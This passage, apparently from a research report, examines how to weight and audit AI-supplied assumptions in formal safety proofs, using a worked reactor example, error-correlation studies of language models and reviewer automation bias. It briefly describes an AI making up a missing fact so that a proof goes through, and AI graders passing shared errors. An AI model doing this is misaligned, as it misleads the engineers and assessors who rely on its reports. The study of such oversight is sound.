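| 2 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 0.050 |

Repetition soon removes the random error, but the total error never falls below 0.05, however many mentions there are. The paper calls these quantities "precision", which normally means the share of claims that are correct, but the formula gives the probability of error. INDRA's belief score is one minus that probability.

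To test the formula, two of the researchers read the original sentences for 1,800 Statements and judged whether each sentence supported the claim. They made 6,022 judgments on 5,709 different mentions. Statements with more mentions were generally more reliable, but some were wrong in every mention. The reading program Sparser extracted the claim that the protein MAOA binds to the protein MAOB from ten different papers. All ten had reported a statistical association between the two, which Sparser treated as physical binding.

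Bachman and colleagues compared their formula with two alternatives. The binomial model has only random error, so it predicts that ten mentions make a claim almost certain. The beta-binomial model lets the error rate vary from one Statement to another. The table shows how well each model fitted the judgments for three readers. Lower numbers mean a better fit.

| Model | Reach | Sparser | MedScan |
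|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 375.4 | 104.7 | 150.1 |
| Beta-binomial | 260.2 | 90.7 | 97.4 |
| INDRA's formula | 259.5 | 91.2 | 96.9 |

The binomial model did much worse for all three readers, which is good evidence that systematic error matters. The other two models were nearly equal, with INDRA's formula slightly ahead for two readers and slightly behind for Sparser. These totals don't show that the mentions of a single Statement were all correct or all wrong more often than INDRA's formula predicts. Mentions are therefore less independent than the formula assumes.

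When several readers find the same claim, INDRA multiplies their probabilities of error. Two mentions from one reader give an error of 0.136 in the example above, while one mention from each of two such readers gives $0.335^2$, or about 0.112. With many mentions from both, the error falls towards $0.05^2$, or 0.0025, far below the one-reader limit of 0.05. The data partly support this. Among claims found only by Reach, those with two mentions were more reliable than those with one, but further mentions helped little. Claims with many mentions from Reach were more reliable when other readers had found them too.

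However, multiplying is correct only if the readers make independent mistakes, and Bachman and colleagues knew that theirs did not. For example, four readers linked the name "TPP1" to the same wrong gene. The researchers assumed independence anyway to keep the number of parameters small.

INDRA's score also estimates only whether a program understood a sentence, not whether the sentence is true. A high score for L1 would mean that the cited paper does state the heat-release law. If three papers had copied the 3 seconds in M1, the formula would count three mentions and give 0.076, even though all three came from one guess.

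Assumptions can also enter a model after the scoring. *From word models to executable models of signaling networks using automated assembly*, an earlier paper by Gyori, Bachman and colleagues (2017), explains that a Statement adds nothing to what its source contains. A simulation also needs details such as the individual steps of a reaction and their rates, which a later stage supplies. The belief score for "MEK1 phosphorylates ERK2" does not apply to a rate that no paper gave. In a reactor model, M1 is this kind of addition.

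### Language models as readers

INDRA's 2023 study used readers that predate current language models. A good language model would probably not confuse a statistical association with physical contact, but it could make systematic errors of its own.

In *indra-belief-model*, a newer tool from Gyori's laboratory, a language model with 26 billion parameters checks each sentence to see whether the original reader extracted the claim correctly. The tool then removes the extractions that the model marks as incorrect and applies INDRA's error model to the rest. In the best reported setup, the language model was right on about 84% of a sample of 501 extractions. The developers warn that results on a smaller set of 200 overstated accuracy by four to five percentage points.

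Adding structured provenance information to every prompt lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, which they attribute to the extra material distracting a fairly small model from the sentence. They now include it only when the identity of a gene or protein is in doubt. They also rejected letting the model look up facts, which didn't help because the model ignored the results once it had reached a verdict. A detailed provenance record may therefore help a human assessor but make an automatic judge less accurate.

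Another approach is to keep only claims on which language models agree. *ChronoMedKG* (Ahmed, Firoozbakht et al., 2026) used two or three models from different companies to extract facts about when disease symptoms appear. It kept a fact only if at least two models extracted it from the same document, which left 460,497 of about 13 million extractions, or 3.53%. Each remaining fact has a credibility score based on six signals, including the type of study, the journal's standing and the agreement among the models.

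Three language models then judged whether the quotations supported the stated ages for a sample of 100 diseases. They reached a clear majority verdict on 91 and found 80 of those at least partly supported. In all 11 failures, the source used a phrase such as "elderly onset", and the extraction kept the phrase but gave no age in years. Agreement between models had not removed this error because it was systematic. Two of the judges, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o-mini, were also extractors, so the audit could have missed other errors that they shared. We found no test of whether the credibility score predicts which facts are wrong, and an assessor would need one before using such a score as a weight.

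### Turning source scores into variance

A weight can also widen a number's uncertainty instead of giving the probability that the number is wrong. In ecoinvent, a database of the materials, energy and emissions involved in making products, whoever enters a figure scores its source from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on five indicators. Version 3 of the database converts each score into extra variance. The scoring table, called a pedigree matrix, goes back to a 1996 proposal by Bo Weidema and Marianne Wesnæs.

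| Indicator | What a score of 5 means | Variance added |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | An unqualified estimate | 0.04 |
| Completeness | Nobody knows how representative the data are | 0.008 |
| Time | Over 15 years out of date, or of unknown age | 0.04 |
| Geography | From an unknown or very different area | 0.002 |
| Technology | From a laboratory or a different technology | 0.12 |

A score of 1 adds nothing. The database treats the logarithm of each figure as normally distributed and adds the five amounts to a basic variance $\sigma_b^2$, which reflects ordinary variation and measurement error:

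$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_b^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{5} \sigma_i^2.$$

Suppose M1 gets the worst score on everything. The added variance is 0.21, so $\sigma$ is about 0.46 if the basic variance is negligible. The 95% range then runs from the figure divided by about 2.5 to the figure multiplied by the same factor. For a figure of 3 seconds, the range is 1.2 to 7.4 seconds.

The main criticism of these factors is that they came from expert judgment, not from measurements of how wrong badly sourced figures are. Andreas Ciroth and colleagues later set out to derive factors from data. Adding the variances also assumes that the five kinds of error are unrelated, although an old figure often describes an old technology.

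M1 illustrates two further problems. First, the matrix limits the uncertainty it can assign. A factor of 2.5 may be reasonable for an estimate based on a similar process, but the error in a number that an AI made up has no limit, and the valve could take 30 seconds. Second, M1 is a limit, while the matrix describes the spread around a central estimate. If the AI meant 3 seconds as a typical opening time, half of the distribution lies above 3 seconds whatever scores M1 gets, so better scores would narrow the range without making M1 more likely to be true.

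### Whether origin predicts error

Weighting by origin makes sense only if some origins lead to more errors than others. The Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, is a good test case because each annotation has an evidence code showing whether it came from an experiment, from a curator using other evidence, or from software with no curator checking the individual result. Many users gave the last group, called electronic annotations, a lower weight or left them out.

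Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz (2012), in *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations*, checked whether electronic annotations deserved this. They took the annotations in a January 2008 release of the database and looked at what had happened to them by January 2011. New experiments had confirmed some and contradicted a few, and others had disappeared. They defined reliability as

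$$\frac{\text{confirmed}}{\text{confirmed} + \text{contradicted} + \text{removed}}.$$

Electronic annotations had an average reliability of 0.52, compared with 0.33 for annotations that curators had made without direct experimental evidence. Much of this gap came from one evidence code, which marks computational results that a curator has reviewed. The database had removed many annotations with this code for mouse genes because of doubts about some of the underlying papers. Without that code, the average for the curators' annotations rose to 0.58, slightly above that for electronic annotations.

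Human involvement therefore made less difference than users had assumed. One weighting scheme had given its highest weight, 1.0, to a code in the curated group. The study does not show that software is as good as an experiment, because it used experiments as the standard of comparison. It also does not show that software can do without people, because most of the electronic annotations, unlike M1, relied on rules and keywords that curators had written.

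Reliability also varied widely within the electronic group. Annotations that software derived from standard enzyme numbers were very reliable, while those it copied between related genes in different species were much less so. All of them had the same evidence code, which Škunca and colleagues recommended splitting.

A later study, *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* (Feuermann, Mi and colleagues, 2025), used the same measure and exposed a problem with it. Experts inferred the functions of human genes from experiments on related genes. New experiments confirmed 2,354 of their earlier annotations and, after review, contradicted none. But the team had removed another 4,809 annotations. If every removal counted as an error, reliability would be about 33%.

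The team reviewed a random sample of 500 removed annotations and found that 7 were wrong and 20 were uncertain. They had removed most of the rest because a more informative annotation made them redundant. Counting only the likely errors gave a reliability of 90–97%. The same annotations can therefore score 33% or 97%, depending on which removals count as errors. The 2012 figures may have been too low for the same reason, although that study did not penalize annotations that a more specific one had replaced. An engineering team that tracked how often people deleted AI-written assumptions would also have to record the reason for each deletion.

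Other evidence shows that origin can matter a great deal. In the enzyme audit by Schnoes and colleagues, the manually curated database had almost no errors in most superfamilies, while average error rates in the mostly automatic databases reached 63%. "Manual" and "automatic" each cover many practices, so their error rates can differ widely between studies. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* advises users to consider the type of experiment and the level of review, not just whether a code is experimental. It advises particular care with large-scale experiments, because nobody reviews their results individually. *Evaluating Functional Annotations of Enzymes Using the Gene Ontology* suggests asking how many sources reached the same conclusion by different methods.

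"AI generation" is too broad a class to have one weight. An AI might calculate a valve's opening time from the speed and travel given in the brief, recall a typical value for valves of that type, or write a number because the proof needed one. Numbers from these three origins are likely to have very different error rates. We found no study that measured error rates by origin class for assumptions in formal world models.

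### From weights to a guarantee

Suppose an assessor does have a probability of error for each assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues' discounted guarantee needs a figure for how likely the model is to be wrong, and these probabilities are one way to get it. If assumption $i$ is false with probability $p_i$, then

$$P(\text{at least one assumption is false}) \le \sum_i p_i.$$

This is called the union bound, and it holds however the errors are related. The following probabilities are invented:

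| Assumption | Probability that it is false |
|---|---|
| D1: heat-transfer coefficient | 0.01 |
| L1: heat-release law | 0.02 |
| H1: maximum feed rate | 0.01 |
| M1: valve opens within 3 seconds | 0.10 |
| M2: quench water never above 25 °C | 0.05 |

The assessor adds up the probabilities in each proof's support set:

$$\text{Jacket cooling: } 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.14$$

$$\text{Emergency quench: } 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.08$$

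If all the assumptions in either set are true, the temperature stays below 95 °C. The quench proof therefore shows that the probability of exceeding the limit is at most 0.08, provided the model leaves out nothing important. The real risk may be lower. For example, if the valve takes 3.1 seconds, M1 is false, but the reactor may still be safe.

Within one proof, it makes little difference whether the errors are independent. If they were, the probability that at least one of the jacket assumptions is false would be 0.136, close to the bound of 0.14. But the bound becomes useless for long lists. With 200 assumptions that each have a 1% chance of being false, the sum is 2, and a probability can't exceed 1.

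Independence matters much more when the assessor combines the two proofs. Both fail if L1 or H1 is false, because both use them. Otherwise, both fail only if M2 is false and at least one of D1 and M1 is also false. The probability that neither proof holds is therefore at most

$$0.02 + 0.01 + P\big(\text{M2 is false, and D1 or M1 is false}\big).$$

If M2 errs independently of D1 and M1, the last term is at most $0.05 \times (0.01 + 0.10) = 0.0055$, and the total is 0.0355. The second proof then cuts the bound to less than half of what the quench proof gives alone.

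If M1 and M2 are not independent, M2 might be false only in cases where M1 is false too. The last term could then be as high as 0.05, which would bring the total to 0.08, the same as for the quench proof alone. The jacket proof would add nothing to the guarantee, although someone could still truthfully report that engineers had proved the reactor safe in two different ways.

The lower figure therefore also depends on the assumption that errors in M2 are unrelated to errors in D1 and M1. This assumption resembles M3, the claim that the pump and the valve fail independently, but it concerns the AI's errors instead of equipment failures. Someone has to justify it, so it should have its own provenance record.

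### Two assumptions from one AI

A single mistake could make both M1 and M2 false because one AI wrote both, even though a valve and a tank of water seem to have little to do with each other. The AI might have given typical values where the proofs need limits. Most valves of this type might open within 3 seconds, and the quench water might usually be below 25 °C, but there could be exceptions to both. The AI might also have assumed a small indoor reactor, when the plant has large valves and an outdoor tank. These mistakes are systematic, like Sparser's misreading of "association".

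Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two sources are wrong together:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. One of their examples has error rates of 10% and 5%, the same rates as M1 and M2. The table adds what each correlation would mean for the two reactor proofs, assuming errors in D1 are independent of errors in M2.

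| Correlation between errors in M1 and M2 | Both false | Bound with both proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.0355 |
| 0.25 | 0.021 | 0.052 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The middle row uses a correlation of 0.25. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available language models judge the same true and false statements, and this was the average correlation between two models' errors. It makes a joint error about four times as likely as it would be if errors were independent. But the study compared two models judging one claim, while M1 and M2 are two claims from one model. We found no measurements for that case, so 0.25 is only an illustration.

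*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the answers of more than 350 models, also shows that language models tend to make the same mistakes. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company were more alike in their errors, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The models in the study are now old, but this pattern gives no reason to expect better models to err more independently.

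Results from Gorbett and colleagues suggest that having one company's AI write M1 and another's write M2 would not help much with this problem. They also trained simple classifiers (probes) to tell from a model's internal activity whether it treated a statement as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered at least as much as their diversity.

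Asking a second AI to check M1 has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that a grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. It often overrated models from its own company even more.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the truth. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a pair of opposite statements, of which exactly one is true. For the reactor, these could be "the valve opens within 3 seconds" and "the valve takes longer than 3 seconds". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. In an example with 100 pairs, both models accept the false statement in 10, and in 6 of these they also accept the true one. The check reveals those 6 but misses the other 4, because a model that accepts the false statement and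 rejects the true one is consistent. An AI that always answers "within 3 seconds" would therefore pass even if the valve took longer.

To justify treating M1 and M2 as independent, engineers would need a reason to think that a mistake in one would not affect the other. For example, a technician could time the valve while someone else logged the water temperature with a different instrument. The two assumptions would then rest on separate evidence, and it would matter much less that the same AI first proposed them.

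### Numbers, ranges and grades

Critics of numerical weights can reasonably ask where the 0.10 for M1 would come from. A probability of error normally comes from a reference class, a group of similar cases with a known error rate. INDRA has one because people checked 1,800 Statements from the same readers. M1 could belong to many classes, such as all numbers that AI systems write, all numbers about valves, or all numbers this version of this AI wrote without a source. Error rates can differ greatly between these classes, as they did between the models that Topaz and colleagues asked for references.

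The rate also depends on what counts as an error. Ahmed and colleagues compared their age ranges with an established database for 2,563 diseases. They found that 50.1% fell within the database's range, or 92.7% if they accepted differences they considered harmless, such as being off by one life stage. A proof usually needs the strict standard, because an assumption with a slightly wrong limit is still false.

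A team could build its own reference class by checking a random sample of the AI's assumptions, but this takes a lot of work. If a share $p$ of the assumptions are false, the chance of finding no errors among $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 10%, the team would have to check 29 assumptions and find no errors. For 1%, it would have to check 299 and again find none. The team would have to repeat this for each new version of the AI, since its error rate might be different.

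False precision is another danger. The bound of 0.0355 looks like a measurement, but it depends on a number somebody made up. If a safety report stated that the reactor was "at least 96.45% safe", the calculation would make a guess look authoritative, which is a form of error laundering.

Defenders of weighting can reply that the assessor does not need exact numbers. Suppose M1 could have any probability of error from 0.02 to 0.40, and M2 any from 0.01 to 0.20. The jacket bound is then between 0.06 and 0.44, and the quench bound between 0.04 and 0.23. If the plant requires a bound of 0.01, neither proof can meet it, whatever the exact weights of M1 and M2, because L1 and H1 alone contribute 0.03. If the plant requires 0.10, the jacket proof passes only if M1's probability of error is at most 0.06. M1's range includes values above and below 0.06, so the assessor can't decide until someone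 has timed the valve.

Sometimes the assessor only has to rank the two AI guesses, M1 and M2. Both proofs use L1 and H1, and the jacket proof also uses D1, so if the assessor thinks M2 is no more likely to be false than M1, the quench proof has the lower of the two bounds whatever the exact numbers are.

Grades such as EG-VAR's "plausible" are rankings of this kind. Giving a conclusion the grade of its weakest premise avoids made-up probabilities, but it gives a proof with fifty plausible assumptions the same grade as a proof with one, although the first is much more likely to contain an error. The order of the grades also needs evidence. Škunca and colleagues found that some users of the Gene Ontology were wrong about which evidence codes were best.

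NUSAP, a notation for uncertain quantities, records a number with separate judgments about its spread and its origin. A similar record for M1 could list the value of 3 seconds, a wide range, the lowest grade for evidence, and the AI session that produced it. The session matters because the grades don't show whether M1 and M2 came from one AI or from two unrelated sources, and the assessor might have grounds to multiply their probabilities of error only if the sources are unrelated.

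## Choosing which assumptions people should audit

An AI can write hundreds of assumptions in the time an engineer takes to time one valve. Rule-based checks like DisMech's can cover every citation, but someone still has to go to the plant to check M1. Software teams already face this problem. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) analyses practitioners' comments on reviewing AI-written code, and one practitioner writes, "The number of reviewers hasn't changed, and neither has the human attention available." If an assessor has 300 machine-supplied assumptions and time to check 60, the provenance records should help the assessor choose which ones to check.

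### Weak basis and strong influence

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced NUSAP in 1990 as a notation for uncertain quantities, named for its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For M1, the first three might be "3", "seconds" and "give or take 1". Assessment is an expert's judgment of how reliable the number is, and pedigree is a set of scores for how people produced it. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, assessment and pedigree cover unreliability and ignorance, which ordinary statistics leave out.

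Many assumptions contain no number. Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2005), in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*, therefore adapted pedigree scores to the assumptions behind environmental forecasts. They published the method in a journal in 2011, as *A method for the analysis of assumptions in model-based environmental assessments*. Experts give each assumption 0, 1 or 2 on six criteria:

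| Criterion | Score of 2 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Situational limitations | Lack of time, money or data hardly affected the choice | Without such limits, the analyst would have assumed something totally different |
| Plausibility | Plausible | Fictive or speculative |
| Choice space | Hardly any alternatives | Ample alternatives |
| Agreement among peers | Many would have assumed the same | Few would have |
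| Agreement among stakeholders | Many would have assumed the same | Few would have |
| Analyst's views and interests | They hardly affect the choice | The choice is sensitive to them |

A seventh score measures influence. Like the other scores, it is lower when an assumption is more concerning, so an assumption with only local effects gets 2 and one that largely determines the final result gets 0.

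The scoring takes place in a workshop:

1. Researchers reconstruct the calculation from documents and interviews, and list its assumptions.
2. Experts correct the list and add whatever is missing.
3. Each expert picks the seven most important assumptions and ranks them. The top one gets seven points, the next six, and so on, and the totals give a group ranking.
4. The group discusses an assumption criterion by criterion, and each expert then scores it alone.
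5. The researchers plot each assumption's average pedigree score against its influence score. Assumptions with a weak basis and a strong influence fall in the diagram's "danger zone".

One test case was a Dutch forecast of deaths and hospital admissions caused by ozone. Five people scored its assumptions. The final list had 24 assumptions, of which 14 received at least one point in the ranking and 4 were weak links. The table shows two of the weak links and two assumptions that were not weak links.

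| Assumption | Average pedigree | Influence | Weak link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between ozone levels and health effects, the only uncertainty is in the relative risk | 0.7 | 0.2 | Yes |
| The global background level of ozone stays constant | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Emissions abroad are the same in both economic scenarios | 0.5 | 1.1 | No |
| Changes in the mix of air pollution do not alter the risk from ozone | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |

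The researchers' original list of 18 assumptions left out three of the four weak links, which the experts added during the workshop. This suggests that an audit of the reactor should start by asking chemical engineers what the model leaves out, because nobody can score an assumption that isn't listed.

The last row of the table shows a problem with the averages. All five participants gave that assumption the lowest score for plausibility and thought it had a strong influence, yet it stayed out of the danger zone because there were few alternatives and their peers would have assumed the same thing. The average suits its original purpose of measuring how much room an assumption leaves for the analyst's own preferences. But a safety proof needs true assumptions, so an assessor should look at plausibility separately and put anything experts call speculative at the top of the list.

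Kloprogge and colleagues warn that the results can depend on who attends the workshop and how it is run. In the ozone group, the facilitator told participants to consider policy relevance as well as influence, and the assumption about emissions abroad ranked second despite its modest influence. The test shows that experts can use the method, but not that the assumptions it singles out are the most likely to be false.

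### Measuring influence on a proof

The experts had to estimate influence because rerunning an environmental model with every alternative assumption would usually take too much work. For a formal model, software can do part of this job. Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek, in *Efficient Generation of All Minimal Inductive Validity Cores*, present an algorithm that finds every minimal set of rules from which a property follows. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the collection of these support sets, they define

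$$\text{MUST} = \bigcap_{S \in \mathcal{S}} S, \qquad \text{MAY} = \Big(\bigcup_{S \in \mathcal{S}} S\Big) \setminus \text{MUST}.$$

A MUST element is in every support set, and a MAY element is in some but not all. The poster *Inductive Validity Cores for Formal Verification* classes every other element as irrelevant to the property. In the reactor, L1 and H1 are MUST elements; D1, M1 and M2 are MAY elements; and M3 is irrelevant to the temperature limit.

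Their example is a switch that turns on a device when either of an aircraft's two altimeters gives a low reading. The property to prove is that the device is on when both readings are low. Either altimeter is enough to prove this, so the rule for reading each one is a MAY element, while the rule that combines the readings is a MUST element. An empty MUST group would suggest that the designers had met the requirement in several separate ways, as one might expect in a fault-tolerant system. Although the reactor has backup cooling, nothing in it compensates for a wrong heat-release law.

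The algorithm doesn't test every combination of rules, because adding rules to a set that proves the property can't break the proof, and removing rules from a set that fails can't make it succeed. In the tests on the poster, finding every support set took about 59 seconds on average, compared with 1.3 seconds for the original proof. The slowest case took about 40 minutes.

This sorting treats each assumption as simply true or false, although a number can also be slightly wrong. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, ask how far a system's parameters can move before it violates its specification. They define the robustness of a controller $C$ as the largest set of deviations $\Delta$ such that

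$$S^{\delta} \,\|\, C \models \varphi \quad \text{for every } \delta \in \Delta,$$

where $S^{\delta}$ is the system with its parameters changed by $\delta$, and $\varphi$ is the safety requirement. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) uses a similar definition for systems that move between separate states.

Computing the whole set is usually intractable, so Zhang and colleagues search for the smallest deviation that causes a violation. In one example, a controller keeps a pole balanced on a cart when each push has a force of 10 newtons, but the pole falls when the force is 20. Because the search relies on simulations, it can miss a violation.

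Suppose a similar analysis of the reactor found that the jacket proof holds for any opening time up to 8 seconds, but the quench proof fails if the water is above 26 °C. The opening time could then be 5 seconds longer than M1 assumes without invalidating the jacket proof, while M2 has a margin of only 1 °C. To compare these margins, the assessor also has to judge how wrong each number might plausibly be, and one degree is a very small margin for a tank that stands outdoors.

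The assumption with the most influence on a result may not be the one most worth auditing. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a delivery vehicle that may slip on five types of terrain. The expected length of its trip is most sensitive to the probability of slipping on terrain 4, but there are already 60 observations of that terrain and only 12 of terrain 1. One more observation of terrain 1 should lower the upper bound on the expected length by 2.74 steps, compared with 0.07 for terrain 4.

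On two larger models, with 100 and 1,053 unknown probabilities, this way of choosing what to observe next approached the true answer faster than three alternatives, including spreading observations evenly. This is good evidence for the idea behind the NUSAP diagram, that people should audit assumptions that have both a weak basis and a strong influence. The tests were easier than an audit, though, because every unknown could be observed at will and each observation took the same effort.

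### Ranking the reactor's assumptions

We can rank the reactor's assumptions in a similar way using the invented error probabilities from the discussion of weighting. Suppose a check confirms one assumption, so its probability of error becomes zero and the others stay the same. The table shows the new upper bound on the probability that neither proof holds.

| Confirmed | Support sets that contain it | Bound if errors in M2 are independent of errors in D1 and M1 | Bound if they may occur together |
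|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.0355 | 0.08 |
| L1 | Both | 0.0155 | 0.06 |
| H1 | Both | 0.0255 | 0.07 |
| M2 | One | 0.0300 | 0.03 |
| M1 | One | 0.0305 | 0.04 |
| D1 | One | 0.0350 | 0.08 |
| M3 | Neither | 0.0355 | 0.08 |

If the errors are independent, L1 is the best assumption to check, even though it comes from a published paper and is much less likely to be false than M1. Confirming all three of the AI's assumptions would lower the bound only to 0.03, because errors in L1 and H1 can still invalidate both proofs. An audit of only the AI's assumptions would therefore miss the most influential assumptions and spend time on M3, which neither proof uses.

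If the errors may occur together, M2 comes first and M1 second. This case is hard to rule out because the same AI made both guesses. The best audit order therefore depends on the source of each guess, which appears in the provenance records but not in the support sets.

Checks also differ in cost. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which studies the time that AI saves, describes a test in which one AI checks another's financial figures. Each lookup costs 3 minutes, nine lookups cover everything, and a missed error costs 10 hours. A full check is worthwhile if the draft is wrong more than $27/600 = 4.5\%$ of the time. In general, a check that costs $c$ and always finds the error is worthwhile if

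$$p > \frac{c}{L},$$

where $p$ is the probability of an error and $L$ is the loss if nobody catches it. Overheating a reactor could cost thousands of times as much as timing a valve, so by this rule nearly everything in a support set deserves a check. The order matters because people can't do all the checks at once.

### What a random sample can show

An assessor could instead audit a random sample. Suppose 60 of 300 machine-supplied assumptions go to people for checking, and they find nothing wrong. If $K$ of the 300 are false, the chance of such a clean sample is

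$$\frac{\binom{300-K}{60}}{\binom{300}{60}}.$$

This is 5.1% for $K = 13$ and 4.1% for $K = 14$, so the assessor can be 95% confident that at most 13 of the 300 are false.

A proof that uses twenty of these assumptions could still depend on a false one. If 13 of the 300 were false and the proof used a random twenty, the chance that at least one of the twenty was false would be about 60%. Thirteen is the worst case that the sample leaves open. The true number may be zero, but to be 95% confident of that, people would have to check 285 of the 300.

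Checking the twenty assumptions that the proof uses would take a third as much work as checking the random sample and would establish far more about that proof, because a false assumption can undermine a proof only if the proof uses it. The proof could still be wrong about the world because the model leaves something out, but sampling the written assumptions would not reveal that either.

Random sampling also does badly when there are few errors but a proof depends on them. If a proof depends on a single false assumption among the 300, a sample of 60 has a one-in-five chance of including it. An AI can produce this pattern without being malicious. When it has evidence for most of a model and needs one more fact to finish the proof, it may make up that fact, and the proof will then depend on it. Random samples are more useful for estimating how often a particular AI makes things up, since that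 does not depend on any one proof.

### How people review what an AI wrote

Choosing the right assumptions to audit helps little if reviewers approve them without checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well 2,784 people recruited online caught errors in suggestions presented as an AI's. Participants saw tables from company reports and judged whether the AI had extracted the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of the suggestions with a wrong digit and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when they had to apply the task's definitions to spot the error.

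M1's most likely flaw is of this last kind. Any engineer would notice "300 seconds", but only one who understands what the assumption is for would notice that 3 seconds is a typical value where the proof needs a maximum.

Half of the participants had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions than the other half. They were no less accurate, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. An audit form could avoid this imbalance by requiring the same work for both answers, so that an engineer who accepts M1 also has to enter a measured time. Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate. A bonus for the best performers made no clear difference.

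Attention may also fall as the work goes on. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the others. They may have been learning the task, and the study did not show that accuracy fell as a result. Developers in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* describe AI-written code as tiring to review, and some believe that polished code gets approved faster because reviewers pay less attention. These are opinions, but they suggest a risk for formal models, which look equally polished whether or not their numbers have a source.

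Plant engineers would probably do better than people recruited online. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine did too, but their evidence of bias was much weaker.

Reviewers may also do better if they give their own answer before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research showing that people rely less on an AI's advice when they have to decide first. For M1, the form could show the question "What is the longest this valve can take to open?" and reveal the AI's answer of 3 seconds only after the engineer has responded.

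### Whether origin labels change scrutiny

An "AI-generated" label might make reviewers look harder or dismiss good work. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments in which evaluators rated identical academic texts lower when a label attributed them to an AI, even if the label was false. Such a bias against the source would not help reviewers tell good assumptions from bad ones.

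Studies of software developers found milder results. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read code that people had written before AI coding tools became available. Some sections were labeled as the work of a fictional AI tool. The label made reviewers take longer but did not change how closely they scrutinized the code.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) had developers review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Labels showed whether the programmer had used AI and was at the most junior level or a senior "principal". The seniority label biased the ratings, but the AI label did not. The two levels were far apart, so a smaller difference in rank would probably have less effect.

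We found no experiment on whether a "peer-reviewed" label makes reviewers less careful, but the seniority result suggests it could. L1, which has a citation, and H1, which has an engineer's name, are the assumptions that can break both proofs. One precaution would be to use origin labels to choose what to audit, then hide the author's name during the audit while still showing the evidence. Nobody seems to have tested this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists provenance traces among the kinds of evidence whose value to code reviewers still needs evaluation.

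### Having a second AI look first

A second AI could read all 300 assumptions and pass the doubtful ones to people. Suppose 15 of the 300 are false. A random sample of 60 would contain three false ones on average. If the AI flagged 60 assumptions, including 12 of the false ones, people would find four times as many errors with the same effort.

AI reviewers can also do work that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the researchers' code and found problems there. One commented, "Human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out". An AI could similarly check every number in a reactor model against the brief and report that the 3-second figure isn't there.

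Comments like these show that such discoveries happen, but not how often. We found no measurement of how much a second AI helps people find false assumptions in a formal model. The closest evidence comes from GANDR's automatic check of legal citations, which was right more often when it flagged a claim than when it passed one.

The claims that a second AI wrongly passes are unlikely to be random. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second AI that also confuses typical values with limits would pass both M1 and M2. One of the 45 scientists noted that two AI reviewers had caught the same resolution problem in a paper, but AI reviewers can also agree on an error.

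Shared blind spots are hard to measure because researchers increasingly use AI to grade AI. In *More Effort or a Different Model?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) study how AI reviewers handle software patches that look plausible but are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the models under test and also coded some of the data. In one part of the study, it and another Claude model coded the reviews without a human check. The researchers disclose this, and each of the three checked 30 of the 90 patches. But if both Claude models missed the same kind of error in that part, the results would not show it.

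A second AI can also misdirect people's attention. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how this could happen in a system of several AI agents. One agent links a change to the wrong issue, and the programmer approves the link without checking it. Later agents summarize the change wrongly and assign it to reviewers with the wrong expertise. In the reactor example, an AI that filed M2 under "plumbing" might send it to someone who knows the pipes but not how warm the tank gets in August.

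People may not check the second AI's findings thoroughly either. One of the 45 scientists thought an AI's criticism seemed correct but had not read all the code, and another used Claude Code to confirm a different criticism. If the engineers also use an AI to confirm findings, one AI will write the assumption, a second will review it and a third will confirm the review without anyone visiting the plant.

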